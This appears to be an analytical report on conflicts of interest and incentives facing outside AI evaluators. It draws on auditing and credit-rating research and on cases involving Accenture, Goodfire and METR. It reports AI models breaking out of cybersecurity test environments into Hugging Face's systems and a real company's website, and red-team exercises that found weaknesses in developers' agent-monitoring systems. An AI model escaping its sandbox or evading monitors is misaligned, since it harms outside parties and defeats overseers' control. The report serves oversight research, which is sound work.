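| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The evaluator's overall miss rate is 20% in every row. A developer that looked only at this rate could not tell whether the evaluator would catch four-fifths of the developer's mistakes or none of them.

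Ghanem and Al-Bander focus mainly on auditors that are themselves AI systems, which may share a model, tools or filters with the system they check, as when an evaluator uses Claude to read transcripts of Claude's behaviour. They cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much independent information as two, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. The judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide. People share weaknesses too. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

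For months, neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that their test machines had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April, but the companies didn't learn of the access until late July. Either could have checked the connection or read the logs more carefully, but both believed the environment was sealed. Anthropic began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a different test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

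The fault also affected more than one client. Irregular had invented a target company for one exercise without realising that its name matched a real website's domain. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the real site and broke into it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing them. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed sooner.

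Sharing an evaluator can make it more likely that a flaw goes undetected in every developer's model, even if the average number of misses stays the same. Suppose four developers' models have the same flaw, and any evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. Four evaluators working independently would all miss it 0.16% of the time, while a single evaluator running the same test on all four models would miss it in all of them 20% of the time. In either case, an average of 0.8 of the four models would pass with the flaw undetected. But separate evaluators would nearly always find the flaw in at least one model, and the other developers could then look for it if they heard about it.

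Adding evaluators helps much less if they all work in the same way. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, a shared cause makes all similar checkers miss certain faults. With a 20% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, these could make up as much as 11% of all faults. A developer and one similar evaluator would together miss 12%, and hiring ten more similar evaluators would lower that only to about 11%. Replacing the first evaluator with one whose misses were fully independent would lower it to 4%. No real evaluator is likely to be that independent, since some faults are hard for everyone to find. But a developer that already uses Irregular would probably learn more from a second firm with its own test environments than from buying more of Irregular's time.

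## What happens to auditors' judgements when the client pays

An outside evaluator can find a serious fault and still describe it gently, because the company that receives the report also decides who gets the next contract. Most outside checking follows this client-pays model, in which an organisation chooses and pays its own examiner. Researchers have little data on how payment affects AI evaluators' conclusions, but they have spent decades studying accountants, pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and factory inspectors.

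### When it pays to soften a report

Suppose an accounting firm discovers a serious problem in a client's accounts. It can report the problem plainly, or choose milder words and keep the client happy. Let *F* be the value of the fees it expects from this client in future, and *q* the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing them. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches the firm softening its report, and *L* what it would then lose in fines, damages and departing clients. Softening pays when:

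*q·F > p·L*

If a client is worth $10 million in future fees (*F*) and an honest report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to leave (*q*), honesty costs the firm $4 million on average. If the chance of discovery (*p*) is 10% and discovery would cost the firm $20 million (*L*), softening the report costs $2 million on average, so the firm comes out $2 million ahead. The firm stops gaining from softening when *p* reaches 20%, because both options then cost $4 million on average. Doubling *L* to $40 million, or halving either *F* or *q*, would also remove the gain.

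The partner who signs the report may have more to lose than the firm. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that a large firm can survive the loss of one client, but the partner's career may depend on that account. They cite studies in which companies were more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so *q* is probably above zero in practice. They also argue that timing favours softening, because an honest auditor loses income and standing straight away, while the penalty for softening is larger but may never come. People facing a sure loss often gamble to avoid it, so some auditors might soften a report even when *p* is a little above 0.2.

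### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives change what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid about 24,000 ($480) for an audit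 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire this kind of auditor. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| Old rule | New rule | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned an auditor at random | Lowers *q*, since the plant could not dismiss the auditor |
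| The plant negotiated and paid the fee | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year | Lowers *F*, since the plant no longer controlled the fee |
| The regulator barely checked the readings | Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning | Raises *p* |
| Accuracy did not affect pay | In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500 | Adds a direct reward for accuracy |

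The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down a reading just below the limit than to take a measurement.

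Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations under the new ones, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the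 limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment cannot show which rule produced the effect. Every plant in the new scheme got the assigned auditor, the central payment and the re-measurement together, and there were too few plants to test each rule separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the rules would work alone. Auditors could take a higher fee without measuring anything if nobody checked. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, whatever the checks. An assigned auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

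The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so there is separate evidence for its effect, though it is weaker. Reported pollution in the plants under the new rules had been falling, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed then could have caused the rise. Two years also gave auditors and the engineers who checked them little time to start colluding. The Gujarat evidence therefore supports changing the whole arrangement, but it does not establish that taking away the client's choice of auditor would be enough.

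### Who pays for a credit rating

The shift from honest to softened reports is harder to see in financial markets, where no engineer can visit and take a second reading. A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Agencies once charged investors for this information. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models.

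Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. An improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well. The increase was also limited to bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating, as one would expect if the fees were the cause. The increase was worth about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year for an average issuer at the time.

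S&P's higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since its earlier ratings might have been too strict. Charging investors does not guarantee neutrality either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so these paying clients also wanted inflated ratings, which let them buy riskier bonds that pay more.

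PPI, a think tank, argues that having issuers pay for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the mortgage markets that broke down in 2008 and 2009, securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But this shows only that the rating agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, which they could have done while rating all of them too highly.

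Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, although politicians and regulators have often hoped that competition would improve ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings were worse at explaining the prices that investors paid. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

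A strong rival gives an unhappy client somewhere else to go, which raises *q*. It may also reduce the future profits that an agency's reputation protects, which lowers *L*. Becker and Milbourn considered both explanations. They also tried to rule out that Fitch had grown in industries where ratings were already getting worse, for example by predicting its later market share from its position in 1995.

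Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of competition is therefore still disputed, and it would be unwise to assume that having more evaluators will make each of them more honest.

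### Who pays for a factory inspection

In 2012, social auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard the auditors had applied, trapped some of the workers. Social auditors check whether suppliers follow rules on matters such as child labour, wages and safety, usually on behalf of the brands that buy from them. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit.

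Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by the same large auditing company. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (5.9 per audit rather than 6.5). This difference was about as large as some ordinary differences between audit teams. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations than teams that did not, and all-male teams recorded about 6% fewer than teams that included women.

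The study compared audits of the same factory, so the gap cannot come from permanent differences between factories. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this decision on a factory's record. But nobody assigned payment at random, and the researchers had no second inspection to show which violations the auditors had missed.

The effect looks much smaller than the one in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One plausible reason is that even when the factory paid, the brand usually decided which factories to audit and had its own reputation to protect. Plants in Gujarat, by contrast, dealt with a regulator that hardly read the reports.

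### Bias that auditors do not notice

In the model, auditors know when they are softening a report. Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that most real auditors do not. People who want to reach a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, and they can do this while believing they are impartial. Auditors also usually judge accounts that the client has prepared, and people tend to be more willing to accept someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves.

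The bias can then build up over several years without the auditor ever having to decide to become corrupt. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a doubtful practice pass in the first year because it is just about permissible. The client goes slightly further in the second year, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was a mistake. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear breach of the rules, and by the fourth both parties are hiding what they did.

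In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of this theory on 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. No fee depended on the answers, so merely imagining the company as their client seems to have shifted some auditors' judgements.

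The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the imaginary client, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some auditors had to work out their own valuation before seeing the question about approval, which should have made them less inclined to go along with the company but had no measurable effect.

A second experiment used 112 members of the public, some of whom acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. After advising their side, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and could earn an extra $3 if it came close to an expert panel's figure. Their estimates still favoured their own side. The reward was small, but the agents had nothing to gain from bias at that stage, which suggests that they believed what they had been saying.

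The misreporting in Gujarat was different because an auditor who writes down a pollution reading without taking it knows that it is invented. Audit firms there became more accurate when the rules changed. A greater chance of discovery can deter that kind of misreporting. It should do less to correct an auditor who sincerely shares the client's view of an ambiguous case, although it might encourage more careful work. Moore and colleagues suggest that people examine their reasoning more critically when they must justify it to respected experts whose opinions they cannot guess, but an auditor can usually guess the client's opinion.

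### The case that auditors can stay honest

The evidence on consulting is less damaging to auditors than these experiments might suggest. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, often for the same companies they audited. Critics expected this to raise *F* and make auditors more lenient. Defenders replied that consulting helps a firm understand a client's business and therefore audit it better.

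Moore and colleagues cite three studies that suggest high consulting fees biased auditors, and six on the other side. Two of those six, by Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew and by Chung and Kallapur, found no reliable link between fees and signs of manipulated profits. When regulators considered restricting consulting in 2000, the industry pointed out that nobody had identified a single audit that consulting had tainted. Moore and colleagues compare this to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer. But researchers found the link between smoking and cancer by studying large groups of people, and studies of large samples of audits have not clearly shown whether consulting biases auditors.

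These studies do not show that the client-pays model is harmless, because all the companies in them paid their auditors. The researchers could only compare clients that paid a lot for consulting with clients that paid less. If an ordinary audit fee is already enough to make an auditor want to keep the client, extra consulting work might add little to that incentive. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality.

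The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier. The two sides disagreed partly about who should bear the burden of proof, and more studies of consulting fees would not settle that question.

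Reputation gives auditors another reason to be honest. A firm with hundreds of clients can lose many of them if investors stop trusting its audits, so *L* may be far larger than the fees from any one client. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat, where the market as a whole produced false reports. They expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate. But studies of whether big accounting firms are more independent have had mixed results.

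The rating agencies made the same argument about themselves. Becker and Milbourn quote a 2007 analyst's note in which S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues", and a similar statement by the chief executive of Moody's. Moody's revenue had grown from $457 million to nearly $2.3 billion in the decade to 2007. Reputation was clearly valuable to the agencies, but that did not prevent the lower-quality ratings that Becker and Milbourn measured over the same period.

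Lawsuits can also make *L* large, depending on how the law divides the damages. American courts could once make an accounting firm pay investors' entire loss if its bankrupt client could not. A 1995 law generally limited the firm to its own share of the damages, unless it had knowingly broken the law. Suppose investors lose $100 million, the firm's share is 20%, and nobody can prove that it acted knowingly. The 1995 law would cut its potential loss from $100 million to $20 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the average cost of softening would fall from $10 million to $2 million, less than the $4 million the firm in the earlier example gains by keeping its client happy.

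### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Both sides of this debate cite Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms until 2002. It audited the energy company Enron, which cut its reported profits by $650 million shortly before it went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen had an internal group of specialists, the Professional Standards Group, to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but Andersen's most senior managers overruled the group's recommendations about Enron's accounts. Employees also moved between the two companies, which made it easier for auditors to see Enron's managers as colleagues.

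Critics of the client-pays model take this as proof that an important client can override good procedures. The specialists had done their job, and the firm's leaders had the authority to act on what they said. Regulators had already found that Andersen helped another important client, Waste Management, hide accounting data while the company overstated its profits by $1.43 billion, but that finding did not prevent what happened at Enron.

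Defenders can reply that Andersen's fate showed every auditor that softening was unsafe. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and its business collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm was no longer operating. The surviving firms knew that *L*, in the model's terms, had turned out to be the entire company.

Andersen's punishment came too late to help Enron's investors, and it does not explain why the firm took the risk. Its leaders may have thought discovery very unlikely. The people handling the account may have cared more about their own careers than about a danger to the whole firm. Or they may have persuaded themselves, year by year, that Enron's accounts were acceptable. Larger penalties would help most if people were putting their careers first, and then only if the penalties fell on them personally.

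All 139 auditors in the 2010 experiment had recently moved to their new employer from Andersen after its collapse. Several worried that the scandal would reflect badly on them, and the group rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounting they were shown. Fear for their reputations may well have made them stricter, although the researchers had also deliberately made the cases doubtful. Even so, the auditors were more lenient when they imagined that the company was paying them.

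### How AI evaluation differs

Anyone who doubted a pollution auditor's reading in Gujarat could measure the same chimney by the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. Accountants have a long rulebook, though it leaves room for judgement. AI evaluators have no settled standard for a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported, and often choose their own tests and thresholds. Two honest evaluators could test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is. A softened report would therefore be hard to distinguish from a reasonable difference of opinion, which keeps *p* low. The ambiguity also leaves more room for bias that evaluators do not notice in themselves.

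Credit raters have a record that others can check. Becker and Milbourn could compare many ratings with later defaults, but they warn that even this feedback is slow and imprecise. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. AI evaluators produce too few comparable reports to build such a record, and a developer will probably have replaced a model before anyone can tell that a report understated a small risk of severe harm.

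AI evaluators have also faced few lawsuits over their reports, so *L* is mostly damage to their reputation. Suppose *p* is 0.02 and *L* is $5 million. The average cost of softening is then $100,000, and if *q* is 0.4, softening pays when the client is worth more than $250,000 in future fees.

Some differences from financial auditing, however, reduce the pressure on AI evaluators to please the client. Good evaluators are scarce and can often replace a lost client, so they risk less by being honest. Some accept no fees at all, though they may have other ties to the developer. A developer may also want to hear bad news. A company gains little when an accountant finds that it has overstated its profits, but a developer that pays for red teaming before a release can fix what the testers find and avoid a public failure. The developer has less reason to welcome the same findings in a published report,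 so an evaluator's candour in private is weak evidence that it will be as candid in public.

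## Financial and personal ties between AI companies and their evaluators

An AI evaluator that upsets a developer can lose more than its fee. The developer may also be its business partner, its potential buyer or the only source of the models it wants to test, and people at the two organizations may be friends, former colleagues or spouses. These ties create a risk of bias, but they do not prove that a report is biased. AI evaluations rarely allow the kind of re-measurement that exposed false readings in Gujarat, so outsiders mostly have to ask how a given tie could change a report and what would prevent that.

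### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring embedded evaluators into the company. On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide some of them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

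*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate Claude. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. The $1 billion is an investment in capacity, so it does not indicate how much Accenture will earn from the evaluations.

The two companies already had a much larger commercial relationship. In December 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own teams to sell and install Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which Amodei called its largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to jointly fund a design centre inside Accenture and develop products for banks, healthcare companies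 and governments.

Because of these joint sales, Accenture could lose money from a critical report even if Anthropic welcomed it. A bank that read the report might cancel a Claude project that Accenture was going to build. Suppose Accenture earned $10 million a year from evaluating Claude and $90 million from installing it for customers. If an alarming report cut the installation business by 20%, Accenture would lose $18 million a year, even if it kept its evaluation contract.

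Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks after the Accenture announcement, lists independence among the qualities evaluators need. It says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic financially, since it is a very large company with many other clients. But a company can have a strong interest in its partner's success without depending on it to survive. Under the SEC's rule for financial auditors, a mutual interest is a warning sign by itself.

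Accenture does have reasons to be honest. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). If customers lost confidence in Claude, Accenture could sell them OpenAI's models instead, although it would still benefit from companies buying AI. Its $1 billion investment will also be worth more if other developers and governments trust its assessments. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models, which is plausible for faults that appear only in real workplaces.

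Studies disagree about whether consulting fees make auditors more lenient, so the evidence from accounting does not settle how much Accenture's joint business with Anthropic matters. Accenture's position is at least unusually visible because Anthropic announced both partnerships publicly, and readers of Accenture's reports can take the relationship into account. Anthropic also admitted that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

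Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" and that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability. This statement will make it harder for Anthropic to blame Accenture if Claude causes harm after Accenture has examined it. However, the statement does not specify who could demand an explanation from Anthropic or what would happen if the explanation were poor.

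### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

Goodfire is a startup that tries to work out why AI models behave as they do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess OpenAI from the inside.

OpenAI also explored buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The talks also covered a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher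 who had moved to Goodfire.

Even a small chance of selling an evaluator could be worth more to its owners than all the fees it earns. Suppose Goodfire would be worth $3 billion on its own and OpenAI might pay $5 billion for it. If a harsh report made the deal one percentage point less likely, the owners would lose an average of $20 million (1% of the $2 billion difference). The executives who approve the report would probably be among those with the most to gain from the sale. This matters only while a sale remains possible, and nobody has reported that the two companies agreed on one.

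Goodfire also has financial backing from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. An embarrassing report about OpenAI might help Anthropic compete, but Anthropic would also benefit as an investor from a $5 billion sale. So it is hard to predict even which way Goodfire's ties would bias its conclusions.

The talks may simply reflect Goodfire's expertise. OpenAI wanted to understand its own failures, and a company that could explain them would be useful as an assessor and attractive to buy. Finding serious faults might even raise Goodfire's price by showing that its technology works. But Goodfire could show this in a private report, so the prospect of a sale gives it little reason to publish the faults.

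OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. A cooling-off period usually delays a person's move from one organisation to another, so it would do little good if OpenAI bought the assessor's whole organisation. Disclosure would help more, provided it covered talks about a sale. Companies normally keep such talks secret, so without disclosure, readers of an assessment would learn of them only if a journalist found out.

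### METR's donors, models and free credits

METR has tried to avoid the problem of fees. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers and relies on donations. Donors pledged roughly $71 million in 2026, which METR says will pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and research on monitoring. METR also plans to study how well AI works without supervision and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

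Developers give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the gift saves it money both on testing the donor's models and on its other work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an evaluator cannot call itself independent if it turns down cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling the tokens, but reasons that giving them away is close to giving money because they are the main product AI companies sell.

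The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. At that rate, a year's use would cost about $10 million. METR could probably afford that out of $71 million, though it would have less left for salaries. It could therefore stop relying on free credits for public models if it decided that appearing independent was worth the money.

METR can get unreleased models only from their developers, and donations cannot replace that access. A developer that disliked METR's last report could give it less time for the next evaluation, offer an older version of the model or refuse access altogether. METR can test public models without permission, but it could not have written its report on rogue deployments using public models alone.

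Several things discourage a developer from punishing METR like this. Anthropic has publicly promised to give evaluators deep access, so journalists would ask why METR had left. METR is also hard to replace and can afford to turn work down. These protections work better against expelling METR, which people would notice, than against gradually restricting what it may see.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. This objection is a fair criticism of the comparison, though not evidence that METR's reports are biased. METR used to describe its role more modestly: in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots and said it had not meant to claim that it was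 providing meaningful oversight. Its role has since grown, and in October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

### Marriages, friendships and job moves

METR helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That leaves open whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the position during the investigation.

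Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. In a report that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

Gyges considers these ties the most serious objection to METR. An accountant would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing a company if they had lived with or dated someone who worked there, and might have one if their boss had. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. The review could supply details missing from METR's general disclosure, including whether the people with close friends at Anthropic work on or approve assessments of Anthropic.

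AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to judging their models. The argument about expertise is strong, because a former Anthropic engineer will know which internal records exist and which reassuring answers to distrust, and METR would struggle to find that knowledge elsewhere. But the engineer may also give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Having the engineer evaluate a different developer would remove most of this bias, but also much of the expertise.

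METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It asks staff to imagine publishing the full details of any conflict among the people working on an assessment. The conflict matters if a reasonable person outside METR would then trust the assessment materially less. This test resembles the SEC's test of independence in appearance, but METR applies it to itself.

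METR's critics disagree about which way its connections would bias it. Some attack its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has directed a lot of money to preventing AI catastrophes. They would expect METR to exaggerate the danger. Gyges expects it to be too gentle with Anthropic. The same report could show both biases if it overstated the risk from AI in general but accepted Anthropic's account of its own precautions too readily. A reader who checks only whether a report sounds alarming would miss the bias in Anthropic's favor.

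### Donors who also invest in AI companies

METR refuses money from AI developers but still has ties to people who profit from AI. Gyges traces one connection through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began before becoming a separate organisation.

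METR seems to have mostly ended that direct connection. However, its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving funded that programme. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14%. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. Even if Gyges is right, this would show only that a donor wanted METR to exist, not that the donor wanted it to be lenient with Anthropic.

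In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic fund.

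Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors funded charities that paid for the inspectors. Most people would probably be suspicious. He anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and some former employees have sold theirs. He responds that he is more concerned with the structure, and whether the public can regard the evaluators as legitimate, than with any individual's intentions.

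His diagram of these relationships is a good guide to where questions should start, but it cannot show how much each relationship matters. It shows a former advisory role and a $10 million grant as connections, though the grant could matter far more. The oil comparison also leaves out the donors' motives. Many of the donors he describes give because they fear AI catastrophes, and they might be disappointed by an evaluator that covered up a danger. But their investments give them a financial reason to want AI companies to do well, so they may have mixed feelings about a report that would lower a company's value.

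Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own test to these wider connections, asking whether they would lower a reasonable person's trust. The wording he quotes concerns conflicts of staff who work on an assessment, but he extends it to donors, who may never speak to those staff. This is reasonable if the aim is public trust, since a reader may care about a donor's investments even if the researchers never think about them.

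### Findings that developers would not have chosen

METR's best answer to its critics is its record of reporting weaknesses in AI companies' systems. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar three-week test with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR could have left the March results unpublished if its friendships with Anthropic's staff had made it unwilling to criticise the company.

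METR also criticised the limits on its own work three weeks after Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss so that readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

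This record rules out the strongest accusation, that METR will not publish anything its hosts dislike, but it is weaker evidence about subtle bias. Anthropic and OpenAI had invited METR to look for weaknesses in their monitoring, and they could repair the ones it found. Concluding that a developer should delay a profitable model would test METR's independence more. Nobody can know whether a team with no friends at Anthropic would have described the same evidence more severely.

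### Which ties could most directly change a report

| Rank | Tie | Documented example | How it could change a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to models and staff | METR and the developers it assesses | The developer narrows access, and the evaluator has less to report |
| 2 | Payment and other business | Accenture and Anthropic | The evaluator softens its findings to protect its income |
| 3 | A possible sale | Goodfire and OpenAI | Executives avoid upsetting a buyer |
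| 4 | Family, friends and former employers | METR staff and people at AI companies | An evaluator gives people they know the benefit of the doubt |
| 5 | Shared donors | METR, RAND and Coefficient Giving | Evaluators avoid conclusions that might displease a donor |

Access ranks highest because a developer can use it to change a report without influencing anyone's judgement. If evaluators get two weeks instead of four, their report will contain less evidence, however honest they are. Gyges treats personal ties as the most important objection and Anthropic's power to remove METR as the least. That order makes sense for judging whether METR would qualify as an independent auditor, but not for judging what could alter the text of a report.

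Payment comes next because a developer can renew or end a contract in response to each report. A possible sale may involve far more money, but the pressure lasts only while the deal is possible. The importance of a personal tie depends on who has it. An evaluator can often move a researcher with a conflict off an assessment, but this is harder when that person leads the organisation, and the tie could then matter as much as payment.

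Donors have the least direct influence on any single report. To change one, a donor would have to care about its conclusions, know them before publication and have a way to pressure the evaluator. Over several years, though, donors help decide which evaluators can grow and what they study. If most of the money goes to research on catastrophic risks, each report may be fair while few evaluators look for more ordinary harms such as discrimination.

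## Who controls access, scope and publication

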